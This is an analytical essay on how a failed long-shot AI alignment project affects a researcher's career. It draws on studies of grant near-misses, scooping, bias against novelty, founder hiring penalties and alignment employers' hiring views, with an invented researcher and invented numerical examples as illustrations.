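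Reviewers use AI too. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, judged 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 to be entirely AI-written and 9% of the submitted papers to be more than half AI text. ICLR's chairs ran two detectors of their own and passed the suspicious reviews to the people in charge of each paper. They also rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference.

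Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, use a mathematical model to ask where this could lead. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between careful reading and relying on surface signs of quality. Here is an example with invented numbers. A careful reviewer accepts 40% of exploratory papers and 20% of the papers designed for acceptance, and a superficial reviewer does the opposite. An acceptance is worth 10 units to the author, and exploratory work costs 1 unit more to do. If a share $y$ of reviews is superficial, the exploratory author is ahead by

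$$10 \times (0.2 - 0.4y) - 1$$

In Liu and colleagues' model, researchers who would rather explore benefit from doing so only while fewer than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Beyond that, even they do better by writing for the reviewers. Papers written that way are quick to produce, so reviewers have more to read and less time for each, and more of them review superficially. A field can settle at either extreme, and once it has, nobody gains by changing alone.

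They offer this as a warning and don't estimate how close any real conference is to the tipping point. They cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals that is consistent with the warning. Human assessors were more likely to pick proposals that people had rated as novel, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was not. If that holds for conference papers, superficial AI reviewing will hurt unusual work the most.

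Now that writing is easier, Ruth could turn her notes into two or three papers on why her approach failed in weeks rather than months. But thousands of other people can do the same, and an employer who knows this will give such papers less weight.

### What alignment employers say they want

Alignment organisations say they already look past the publication list. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a training programme, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. They described a field with many able junior people and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations short of supervisors cannot train new hires, so they are extremely selective and hire only people who can work with little supervision.

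MATS reports that these employers give more weight to having worked with the candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trust, than to credentials, interviews or even publications.

MATS chose whom to interview and describes its findings as a summary of impressions. It also has a stake in the results, since it offers the kind of long, supervised placement that produces a trusted endorsement. An employer can truthfully say that papers matter less than references and still use papers to decide whose references to request.

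The interviewees expect AI to raise the hiring bar. Some teams at leading AI companies said that how they work had "completely changed" in three years, and that they are moving towards AI agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers get much more out of these agents because they notice badly designed code, which junior engineers often accept and somebody has to rewrite later. The organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people who can judge which research is worth doing.

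Employers now mostly want what MATS calls Iterators, people who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Most of the technical organisations expect Connectors, people who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the day-to-day experiments. That could help somebody like Ruth, who spent three years trying to start a new line of research, but because she failed, her record doesn't show whether she would make a good Connector or merely wanted to be one. The forecast may also be wrong. A respondent who had worked on the new edition told a reader that nobody had formally checked the 2024 edition's predictions, though the categories still seemed sound.

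The other half of the forecast is worse for Ruth. The obvious way back into the field after a failed long shot is a junior job running other people's experiments, which needs only technical skill and quickly produces results that employers can easily assess. If AI agents take over that work, people like her lose their easiest way back.

### Code, posts, references and trials

Code is the substitute that outsiders can check most easily, because they can run it. It might carry more weight than papers as trust in papers declines. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of AI-generated research in which checkers who saw only the manuscripts detected problems with 53.7% accuracy, while those who also saw the files behind them reached 81.5%. But a theorist may have no code at all, and the companies MATS spoke to want people who can find their way around very large shared codebases, which a small experiment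 written by one person does little to show.

Forum posts can help a researcher's reputation within the alignment field but hurt it elsewhere. Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a community forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members. A nonprofit's research lead may well have read Ruth's posts, but a university committee probably has not, and might think less of her if it had. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that the forum's odder claims lead some established academics to dismiss its users as confident amateurs.

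References can replace papers if the employer trusts the referee. In the invented example above, 4% of the applicants with fewer than three papers were excellent. Suppose Ruth's senior colleague is known to endorse 60% of the excellent people she works with and only 5% of the others. Her endorsement is then twelve times as likely for an excellent candidate, so it raises the odds that Ruth is excellent from 4:96 to 48:96. That is a probability of one in three, compared with 28% for applicants with three papers. An ordinary academic reference is much less informative. If a professor praises 95% of excellent students and 90% of the rest, praise raises the probability only from 4% to about 4.2%. One of MATS's interviewees complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant", and MATS proposes that mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering qualities such as research taste,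 speed and independence.

Relying on references shuts out people who have no contacts in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that dealing with somebody he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so a gifted theorist who has never worked in either may have no referee the employer has heard of.

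A work trial lets a stranger show what they can do. Some organisations told MATS that they would like four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them screen four or five times as many people as the current three-month fellowships. But they also said that three months is often too short to tell whether somebody is independent or only works well under close supervision. In four weeks, an employer can learn that Ruth writes clean code and gets on with colleagues, but not whether she was right to spend three years on her definition.

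### Three applications

Ruth applies first for a PhD. The busiest machine-learning groups can fill their places with people who already have papers, so her best argument there is her colleague's letter, if somebody on the committee recognises the name. She has better prospects in a less fashionable area. According to the guide from Parenthetically Speaking, professors in areas with few good applicants may admit students with notable weaknesses, and a professor of logic or theoretical computer science could also judge her notes. A PhD would largely reset her record, because later employers would look at what she published during it. It would also take several years, and she would be wise to include some incremental work. But one student, Musser reports, told Bergstrom that an academic career was so likely to end in defeat that he was willing to gamble aggressively. That is reasonable for a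 student with other options, but less so for someone who would be risking a second failure.

Ruth would probably be rejected at an AI company's first CV screening. Google DeepMind's job adverts say that it accepts practical experience in place of a doctorate, but a recruiter with several hundred easier CVs still to read has to decide whether three years of unpublished theory count. According to MATS, the companies mostly use their own engineers to fill jobs putting safety methods into products. That leaves research roles, for which they sometimes consider outsiders with a particular skill, such as testing language models for dangerous behaviour. Ruth could learn such a skill in six months, ideally on a fellowship if she could get one, and apply again.

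The nonprofit's research lead has far fewer applications and knows Ruth's colleague. The lead phones the colleague to ask what Ruth did when the main idea started to fail, and reads twenty pages of the notes. The rejected paper hardly comes up. Ruth gets a four-week trial for a post on a team of five. The trial may not lead to the job, so she has to be able to afford the month.

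## What early setbacks and unusual work do to scientific careers

Ruth's trial will settle what she does next year, but it is harder to know whether her three lost years will still count against her a decade from now. Most people who have measured how careers recover from setbacks studied biologists, because health research has unusually good records of grants and results.

Scientists can fail to win a grant, be narrowly beaten to a result, or work for years and find nothing. A failed alignment bet nearly always means finding nothing. There are good studies of scientists who lost grants or were beaten to a result, but there seem to be none of scientists who found nothing, so applying this evidence to Ruth requires extrapolating from other kinds of setback.

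### Just missing a grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its standard grant, the R01, averages $1.3 million over five years. Reviewers score each proposal, and the scores largely determine who gets funded. Applicants just below the funding line scored almost the same as those just above it, so comparing the two groups is close to running an experiment.

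*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared scientists who narrowly won NIH funding with those who narrowly missed it, using applications from 1990 to 2005. The sample included 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses, all of whom had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and scored within five points of the funding line. Before the decision, the groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including publications, citations and the standing of their institutions.

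The near misses were more likely than the winners to leave the NIH system. A year after the decision, the share still active, meaning that they would apply for or receive another NIH grant, was 11.2 percentage points lower among the near misses. The gap was 11.8 points in the seventh year and then narrowed. Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss added 12.6 points to the chance of leaving the system for good within ten years. Some of these people will have moved to companies or found other funders, so they did not all leave science.

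The near misses who stayed published about as many papers over ten years as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hit papers (among the 5% most cited in their field and year), compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers, even though the near misses received $0.29 million less NIH money per person.

Selection probably doesn't fully explain the near misses' advantage. If rejection drove out the people who would have written the weakest papers, the average for those who stayed would rise even though nobody had improved. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the winners with the most papers and the fewest hits, which favored the winners who remained, but the near misses' odds of a hit were still about 17% higher. They also looked at clear winners, who had scored well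 above the line and had much better earlier records than the near misses. The near misses matched them over the next ten years, so it's unlikely that the gap arose only because the narrow winners got worse.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. A stricter analysis, which relied only on which side of the line a score fell, also favoured the near misses, but the p-values were 0.041 for hit papers and 0.046 for citations, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. When Wang and colleagues combined that analysis with the deletions and counted hits per person, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample. They also couldn't determine what the near misses had done differently. New collaborators, institutions and research directions did not explain the gap, and the only change they noticed was a slight shift towards fashionable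 topics. Effort and determination remain possible explanations, but they could not measure either.

This study can make early rejection look beneficial, even though rejection may drive people out of the field. Suppose that 90 of every 100 winners and 78 of every 100 near misses stay active, and that each person who stays writes ten papers. At the hit rates above, the winners produce about 120 hit papers and the near misses about 126, but twelve more of the near misses leave the field.

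Winning early funding doesn't make a career safe either. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) followed 1,496 scientists who won their first major grant from the NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% of them had not won another.

Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell how far their finding extends beyond near misses. It might somewhat encourage an alignment researcher whose request for a second grant falls just short, but someone who applies after three years without results will often fall far short. Most of the NIH applicants also had a laboratory and a good record to go back to, and nobody had shown their ideas to be wrong.

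### Losing a race to publish

When another team publishes first, scientists often abandon their own project, leaving no published record of it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found a field where many of these projects remain visible. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive hides the upload until the paper appears, or for a year if none does.

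Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a team had already uploaded its protein structure when a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public. They compared the winners with the losers.

Losing projects were usually still published, at a rate only 2.6 percentage points below the roughly 88% for winning projects. Their papers were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, or about 44% of the pair's total. Reputation affected the split. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one took 65% of the citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one took only 46%.

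Losing a race hurt novices more than experienced scientists. Hill and Stein defined novices as people who had first published no more than seven years before the race. Among novices on winning teams, 46.9% published something else in the life sciences within five years, and losing lowered that share by 5.8 percentage points. For more experienced scientists, the drop was 0.6 points. Losing also reduced citations to later work by 34% for novices and 16% for experienced scientists, but it did not significantly change the number of papers they published.

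The NIH near misses seem to have improved after their setback, but the people who lost races did not. One possible reason is that other scientists can see who came second, while hardly anyone sees a rejected grant application.

Teams from the top 50 universities won somewhat more often, so losing wasn't entirely luck, but adjusting for differences like this barely changed the estimates. The career effects were smaller and less certain after ten years. Hill and Stein think the penalty may be larger in structural biology than in a field like economics, because a protein has one right shape and a second paper on it adds little.

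The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey, about 9% of those invited, put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. They expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, nearly three times the actual gap. Researchers considering a long shot may exaggerate its dangers in the same way, but nobody has the data to test this.

### Finding nothing

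Unlike a team that loses a race, Ruth can't prove that she solved her problem. No study seems to have compared the later careers of scientists whose projects found nothing with those of similar scientists whose projects worked.

The main obstacle to studying these effects is that failed projects leave few records. *Negativland*, an article about unpublished findings in psychology, cites an analysis of more than 4,600 publications from many disciplines, in which the frequency of papers reporting support for their hypothesis rose by 22% between 1990 and 2007. The Protein Data Bank doesn't help, because a team that never determined its protein's structure has nothing to upload.

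A funder could do the study using its own records of whom it paid and what they promised. It could ask outside experts which projects had failed, then trace everyone ten years later. Separating bad luck from lack of ability would be difficult, because weaker researchers probably fail more often and there is no funding cutoff that splits near-identical people into two groups. The funder would need to compare projects that looked equally promising at the start. It could identify these from reviewers' scores of the proposals, although the scores are noisy.

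Until someone does this, the size of the damage is a guess. It is probably larger than for the NIH near misses, because three years without a paper are visible on a CV and a rejected application isn't. The people in both studies also had something else to show, either earlier publications or a finished structure. On the other hand, a researcher who finds nothing has at least had the time and money to learn from the attempt, unlike an applicant who narrowly missed funding.

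### Moving to another field

Many people whose bet fails will have to change subject, and their new work may have less impact as a result. Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and several colleagues, two of whom also worked on the near-miss study, described this "pivot penalty" in *Nature* in 2025. Using millions of papers and patents, they measured how far each researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the researcher's earlier papers. The further people moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had. The penalty also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed or drew people into new areas, so it probably isn't explained only by weaker scientists being more likely to switch.

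In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the working paper's data but thought the paper neglected the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. If a newcomer's work takes longer to get noticed, early citation counts will make the move look worse than it was.

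The measure needs earlier papers for comparison, so it cannot cover someone who has published nothing. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, a study of PhD admissions at an American university, is more relevant to a researcher like Ruth. It reports that applicants who were changing discipline were less likely to be admitted, even though they had no reputation in their old field to lose. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

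In the same study, a reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence for this is suggestive. If Ruth applies to study logic, a letter from a logician who has read her notes might help more than another letter from an alignment researcher. She should also choose a field whose methods she already uses. Logic may be closer to her current work than experiments on language models, even though the experiments would keep her in alignment.

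### Carrying on with unusual work

Ruth might instead stay with the kind of question she started on and eventually publish something original. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied what happens to such papers. They treated a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel the more distant those journals were from each other.

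Highly novel papers were riskier but did better on average. According to a post by the three researchers for Social Science Space, these papers had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year than comparable papers with no new combinations. Their citation counts also varied about 15% more, so more of them had very high or very low counts.

Moderately novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in their first five years and had a clear advantage only after at least nine, according to the researchers' column for VoxEU. *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), their summary for LSE, reports that highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often their articles are cited, was 18% lower than for comparable papers.

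Nine years is longer than the usual probation for tenure, so an assistant professor who publishes a moderately novel paper in the first year will face the review before the paper's advantage shows. The wait may be shorter in machine learning, where citations probably build up faster than in most sciences. All of this applies only to unusual work that was published, so the failures are missing here too.

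If unusual work takes years to gain recognition, funders who judge young scientists on their records will undervalue those who do it. The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research and told its panels not to shy away from risk. Yet in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found that ERC applicants with highly novel work in their records were less likely to get a grant than those without it. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants and those at less prestigious institutions, and it applied even to people with excellent publications.

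*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, a 2022 working paper, started with 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013. It counted an applicant's record as highly novel if at least one paper from the previous five years was among the 1% most novel in its field. It excluded applicants who had published nothing in those five years, leaving 8,717 applications from people with 18 papers on average. The sample therefore lacks the thin publication records that matter most for alignment, and the penalty for highly novel records fell on people who had published a lot.

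Veugelers and colleagues suggest that younger applicants might do worse because their unusual papers have had less time to gain citations, and because reviewers more readily trust an unorthodox idea from someone well known. The procedure may also contribute. In the first round, a panel reads 100 to 200 short proposals with CVs and advances only a little over 20% of them. Panel members with that much to read are likely to rely on journal names and citation counts, as machine-learning employers rely on publication lists.

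The researchers could not read the proposals or the panels' comments, so they had to treat a novel record as a sign of a risky proposal. Some people with novel records may have proposed safe projects, or risky ones that were simply poor. A reply in Science|Business argues that the panels must be choosing well on the whole, because ERC grantees write far more than their share of highly cited papers and regularly win major prizes. That is true, but a panel can pick excellent people and still pass over equally good ones whose work is stranger. The pattern is also not unique to the ERC. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied all applications to a leading Swiss programme and found that scientists with novel records were more likely to apply, but got lower ratings and won less often.

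Veugelers and colleagues also found that early-career researchers who won a grant later published more highly novel work than those who lost, partly because the unsuccessful applicants cut back on such work. They cautiously suggest that these applicants learned that the system does not reward novelty. The NIH near misses' slight shift toward fashionable topics would fit this explanation, but the evidence for that shift is weak.

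Cutting back may well be sensible for a young scientist who has to apply again. It is worse for a funder that wants long shots, because rejecting an unusual applicant can also end work the applicant might have done with other funding.

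## How employers treat founders whose startups failed

Like researchers on long shots, people who start companies put years into something that will probably fail, and many then need an ordinary job. Management scholars have sent employers applications from fictitious founders, asked recruiters to choose between founders and other candidates, and tracked the jobs real founders took afterwards. They find that employers respond less often to applicants who have run their own company, a pattern known as the founder penalty. But some groups of founders do well later, including people whose companies failed.

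### 2,400 applications

Botelho and Chang (2023), in *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, applied for 2,400 entry-level software engineering jobs in six US metropolitan areas as fictitious candidates. They randomly assigned each candidate a history of founding a successful company, founding a failed one, or never founding one. The candidates' education and skills were otherwise the same, so any gap in replies reflects how employers reacted to the startup rather than other differences between founders and non-founders.

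Botelho and Chang registered their design in advance and did the work by hand. Chang spent eight to ten hours a day applying for jobs for a month and a half, and Botelho checked 36 email accounts daily, as they explained in Moser's *Interview with IOM Best Entrepreneurship Paper Award*.

Applicants who had never founded a company got a callback, meaning a request for an interview, from 24% of their applications. Founders got one from 13.6%, which is 43% fewer. Failed founders did better than successful ones, at 16.2% against 10.9%. (The exact rates come from a blog post about the study, *Are Founders Discriminated Against If They Look For Jobs?*, and agree with the rounded figures in Botelho and Chang's appendix.)

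The 43% covers both failed and successful founders, so it overstates the penalty for those who failed. They received about 32% fewer callbacks than people who had never started a company. To get ten interviews, a failed founder would have to send about 62 applications and a successful founder about 92, compared with 42 for someone who had never started a company.

The penalty was larger at older firms. The rates below come from adding up rounded figures in the appendix, so they are approximate.

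| Age of the hiring firm | Never a founder | Failed founder | Successful founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 23% | 14% | 7% |
| 10 years or less | 25% | 19% | 16% |

Firm age mattered most for successful founders, and even for them the evidence of an effect is fairly weak (p < 0.10). The penalty for failed founders was only about 3 percentage points smaller at young firms (standard error 4), a difference that could easily be chance.

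### Why successful founders did worse

Recruiters called failed founders more often than successful ones. If they had mainly doubted founders' ability, they would have favoured the successful ones. Botelho and Chang conclude that recruiters worried more about whether a founder would stay and fit into an organisation that somebody else runs. Successful founders are the bigger worry on both counts because they have more reason to start another company.

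Another possibility is that founders looked overqualified for entry-level work. Botelho and Chang tested this by sending 400 more applications, for mid-level jobs, from a successful founder and a non-founder. The founder's callback rate was still less than half the non-founder's. Botelho and Chang also interviewed 20 recruiters, who admired founders' abilities but expected them to get bored, leave and perhaps take talented colleagues with them. Employers judge recruiters partly on how long their hires stay, so a recruiter may be blamed if a founder they hired leaves within months, but loses little by rejecting a talented one.

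The experiment can only show which of the recruiters' concerns was stronger. They may have taken failure as a mild sign of weakness and still preferred failed founders because those founders seemed less likely to leave.

### Which recruiters penalise founders

Ding, Lee and Shapiro (2023), in *Are entrepreneurs penalized during job searches?*, recruited 275 managers with hiring experience and offered them $15 each to read four résumés and choose the best candidate for a management job. Two of the candidates had most recently been founders and two had been executives. To make the résumés comparable, Ding and colleagues disguised 95 real ones, asked 335 students which were most alike, and kept the four most similar. They then assigned the founder and executive roles at random.

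The managers were 23% to 29% less likely to choose a founder, depending on the statistical method. About 44 out of 100 managers chose one of the founders, compared with the 50 expected if the role had made no difference.

The penalty was largest among managers who had never considered starting a company. Ding and colleagues report that these managers had 60% lower odds of picking a founder. They picked one about a third of the time. Managers who constantly thought about starting a company showed no penalty. The two groups had only 68 and 50 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

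Managers at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees did not penalise founders if they had considered starting a company themselves, but such managers at larger firms did penalise founders somewhat. Ding and colleagues suggest that large firms want specialists who conform, whatever the individual recruiter thinks of founders.

In a second study by Ding and colleagues, 325 business undergraduates rated founders and executives, according to the Strategic Management Society. Students who wanted to start companies gave founders higher marks for competence, leadership and impact. A founder's experience can therefore look like a strength or a weakness depending on who reads the résumé, though students rating strangers are in a very different position from managers filling a post.

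### Men, women and the type of job

Kacperczyk and Younkin (2022), in *A founding penalty*, also sent out invented applications, but for jobs in marketing, accounting and finance. According to Younkin's college, the Lundquist College of Business, each employer received applications from two 27-year-old graduates who had left a large company two years earlier, one for a mid-sized firm and the other to start a business. Male founders got far fewer interviews than men who had not founded a company, while female founders faced little or no penalty. They argue that employers do not think of women as typical founders and so do not suspect them of founders' typical faults.

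Other researchers have not found the same pattern. In Botelho and Chang's experiment, a failed startup lowered callbacks by about 9 percentage points for men and 5 for women, a difference that could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues found no effect of gender. Milan Miric, Botelho and others studied the careers of former founders and found that women faced a steep penalty when they returned to ordinary employment, according to the Smith School of Business' *How Much is the Experience of Female Founders Worth*. These studies cover different occupations and outcomes, from first callbacks to careers, so the role of gender remains unsettled.

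Botelho and Chang tested the market for software engineers directly and found a substantial penalty for founders. Their result should therefore count for more than Younkin's comment to his university that founders face no real bias in IT because demand for workers is so high. The penalty suggests that strong demand for a skill does not protect founders who have it.

Kacperczyk and Younkin are less clear than Botelho and Chang about what worries employers. In an earlier abstract they wrote that employers see former founders as less competent and a worse fit, but in the published abstract of *A Founding Penalty* they wrote that employers see them as less committed and a worse fit. Younkin has also said that human resources executives take a failed company as "an indication that you're not really skilled". Doubts about ability probably play some part, perhaps more in marketing than in software,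 where an employer can set a coding test.

### What founders do next

In *Failing Just Fine* (2023), Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues followed 12,043 founders who had raised venture capital, which is money from investors who back many young companies in the hope that a few become very valuable. To compare jobs across industries, they scored each job title's seniority by how many years after college the typical holder first reaches it. A software engineer at one of the largest IT firms scores 5, a lead software engineer 12 and a director 22.

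Amornsiripanitch and colleagues matched each founder with people who had graduated from a similar college at about the same time, started their careers at the same level, and held an equally senior job in the same industry just before the founder started the company. In their first job after the startup, founders were about three years more senior than their matches, and their estimated pay was about 20% higher. Failed founders gained slightly less than successful ones. They counted a company as a failure if it went out of business, sold for less than its investors had put in, or stayed private and raised no money for three years.

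These founders already stood out before their startups. Their average job before the startup scored nearly 15, while the typical career in the data peaks at about 12. The matching removes some of this advantage but doesn't account for whatever made investors choose them, so Amornsiripanitch and colleagues describe their results as suggestive correlations.

The measure also overstates how well founders do. Chief executive was among the most common titles after a startup, and someone who starts a second small company can take that title on the first day. The pay figures are estimated from the median for each occupation, not from what these people earned. After an average of 4.6 years at the startup, failed founders had job titles only about 2.5 years more senior than before, which suggests that the people they were matched with had barely advanced over the same period.

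Studies of entrepreneurs in general, most of whom never raise venture capital, are less encouraging. A review by Ding and colleagues concluded that most studies find lower pay soon after people return to employment, while the long-term evidence is mixed. They report that in Belgium, people who had run a business earned about 27% less five years after leaving it than people who had never run one.

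Ding and colleagues also describe a more hopeful American study by Manso (2016). People who had tried entrepreneurship earned more than people who never had, and those whose attempt lasted under two years earned no less. In Danish and American data, about a quarter of entrepreneurs stop within a year and 40% to 50% within five years. People can limit their losses by stopping when a business looks hopeless, so the pay of those who carried on for years is a poor measure of the risk of trying.

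### How employers can penalise founders who later do well

Botelho and Chang studied applicants for entry-level jobs who were at the start of their careers. *Failing Just Fine* studied venture-backed founders, most of whom had already been managers or executives, and 70% of whom had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Investors had also vetted these founders, which gives a later employer a second opinion on their ability.

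They probably found work in different ways too. Botelho and Chang measured how employers respond when a stranger answers a job advert, but an experienced founder knows investors, customers and other founders who can introduce them to employers. Botelho told Moser that there is still a market for the talent of founders who fail, and that they should think about how to use their networks. He also said a recruiter can block nearly any applicant unless somebody very senior insists on hiring them.

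Some employers also value founders more than others do. Ding and colleagues cite a Portuguese study in which former entrepreneurs tended to get more senior positions, but at smaller firms. Founders may do badly with large, old employers and well with others, and an average over all applications would still show a penalty.

Finally, when there are plenty of jobs, a lower callback rate mainly makes the search longer. Using Botelho and Chang's rates and treating each application as independent, an applicant with no startup on their CV has a 99.6% chance of at least one interview from 20 applications, and a founder whose startup failed has a 97% chance. With five applications, the chances are 75% and 59%. A software engineer in a large city can easily find 20 employers, but an alignment theorist may struggle to find five.

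### The value of a job to go back to

Stopping early limits the loss only if the person can find a comparable job afterwards. In an invented example, a job pays 100 a year and a four-year research project pays 40. The project has a 10% chance of success, which would be worth 1,500 to the researcher. After one year, there is an 80% chance that the idea turns out to be hopeless. If it doesn't, the project has a 50% chance of succeeding.

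A researcher who must commit to all four years gives up 240 in pay for an expected gain of 150, and would do better to stay in the job. If the researcher can stop after a year, the average pay given up falls to 96, which is 60 for the first year plus another 180 in the 20% of cases where the idea survives. The researcher then comes out 54 ahead on average.

Now suppose that anyone who fails also loses 100 through months of job hunting and a lower salary afterwards. The researcher fails 90% of the time, so the average loss is 90, which lowers the project's value from 54 to −36 and makes it a bad bet again. If an employer promises to take the researcher back at the old salary, the loss disappears and the project is worth 54 again.

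The promise can be shorter than four years. A one-year guarantee protects the researcher in the 80% of cases where the idea turns out to be hopeless by then, leaving only a 10% chance of failing later without protection. The average loss falls from 90 to 10, so the project is worth 44. But if it takes all four years to find out that the project has failed, a one-year guarantee is worth nothing.

A guarantee would therefore suit some long shots much better than others. The Alignment Research Center may know within a year that its approach has failed, so a year's leave would cover much of the risk of joining it. But Ruth's search for a definition could have looked promising for all three years. With a guarantee, the researcher also returns to people who have already seen them work, so no recruiter has to guess at their ability or commitment. The employer, however, would have to hold a post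 open for someone who may never come back, and recruiters already dislike hiring founders for much the same reason.

### How far the comparison applies to research

A founder's effort is easier to see than a theorist's. Even a failed company usually leaves a product or some customers, and sometimes former employees who can describe what the founder was like to work for. Researchers writing in Fortune (2023) say recruiters find it harder to judge entrepreneurs who worked alone, because they cannot tell how well they will perform with others. Ruth worked mostly alone, on a problem that few people understand. Her nearest equivalent to venture capital is a competitive grant from a funder who knows the field, and it will impress only employers who have heard of the funder.

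Ruth's skills are also less transferable. Botelho and Chang gave founders and non-founders the same skills on paper, so recruiters had no obvious reason to think the founders could no longer program. Ruth has spent three years getting better at something few employers need. The researchers in Fortune interviewed a former bakery owner who had applied for a front-office job and was told it was a pity the firm wasn't hiring a baker. A recruiter who sees three years of alignment theory may be just as quick to decide what Ruth can do. At an ordinary software company, her penalty could well be larger than the failed founders' 32%.

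If Ruth applies for jobs outside research, recruiters may suspect that she will leave as soon as she wins another grant. The preference for failed founders suggests that she should make clear that the project is over and explain why the idea didn't work. Alignment groups should worry less about this, because they hire partly for the independence that puts off corporate recruiters.

Botelho and Chang's recruiters were least interested in the founders who had succeeded, whereas alignment groups would be competing for Ruth if she had found her definition. A startup's outcome is weak evidence of its founder's entry-level programming ability, but the outcome of a research project is direct evidence of research ability. A research employer will therefore count failure as evidence against a candidate's ability, and how much it should count depends on how often good researchers fail.

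Suppose an employer thinks Ruth is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary, and that 6% of excellent researchers would have succeeded at her long-shot project, compared with 1% of ordinary ones. Her failure lowers the probability that she is excellent from 50% to only about 49%. If she had failed at an incremental project that 90% of excellent researchers and 60% of ordinary ones complete, the probability would have fallen to 20%. Failing at a long shot should therefore harm a researcher's reputation much less than failing at a safe project.

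Founders benefit from this reasoning because employers know that most startups fail. Alignment projects have no well-known failure rate, so an employer who doesn't realise that Ruth's project was a long shot may judge it like any other. Even an employer who does realise may wonder why she produced so little else in three years. Excellent researchers often get a useful lemma or good software out of a failed project, so the lack of by-products may count against Ruth more than the failure itself.

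Who reads the application probably matters at least as much for researchers as for founders. The managers who applied no penalty in Ding and colleagues' experiment were those who constantly thought about starting a company. For Ruth, the equivalent is a reader who has attempted or seriously considered a long shot, and such a reader is more likely to run a small alignment nonprofit than to screen CVs at a large company. But there are few of these nonprofits, so she cannot make up for a lower response rate by sending more applications, as a software engineer can.

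The later success of venture-backed founders is a poor guide to Ruth's prospects, because they had senior jobs and investors' approval before they failed. It is a better guide to the prospects of a senior engineer who left an AI company for a well-funded long shot. If the project failed, the engineer could probably return to a job about as good as the old one, though this would be harder for a theorist than for someone who had kept writing code. Ruth is more like Botelho and Chang's young applicants, except that she has fewer places to apply.

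## What became of people who tried: two independent researchers and a closed programme

Ruth is invented, but several people who took similar risks have written about what happened to them. Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and gave up. John Wentworth left a job in data science and found funding to pursue his own ideas. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, researchers and engineers spent three years on a largely secret programme that their leaders then judged a failure.

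### Four years in Kagoshima

Möhn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, lists what he did month by month. He finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 with very good grades and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. In April 2016 he began a year as a research student at the local university, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. He also spent much of that year applying for jobs and internships at alignment organisations.

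From April 2017 to the end of 2018 he supported himself with part-time work. He began programming a known planning algorithm, hoping that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on catastrophic risks, would hire him. Ought, a research nonprofit, turned him down, but he wrote improvements to its software anyway.

Paul Christiano then funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn wrote a program based on one of Christiano's ideas, defined 23 possible research projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time and ran experiments. He mentions a research funder for only these nine months out of about 48.

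When the money ended, he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and to a second fund with similar aims, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects, admitted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams. He couldn't find money to live on while it ran, and in March 2020 he announced he was leaving.

He had decided he needed $5,000 a month in funding, which he says sounds like a lot to a student but not much to a machine-learning engineer. He had to pay his own social insurance out of it and save for months without income.

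### How much of it was the long shot

Möhn says that people treated him well and that he was the only one who should have acted differently. His results were not obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He hadn't built strong relationships with anyone who could have vouched for him to the fund managers. He also dawdled, and got this under control too late, at the start of 2020.

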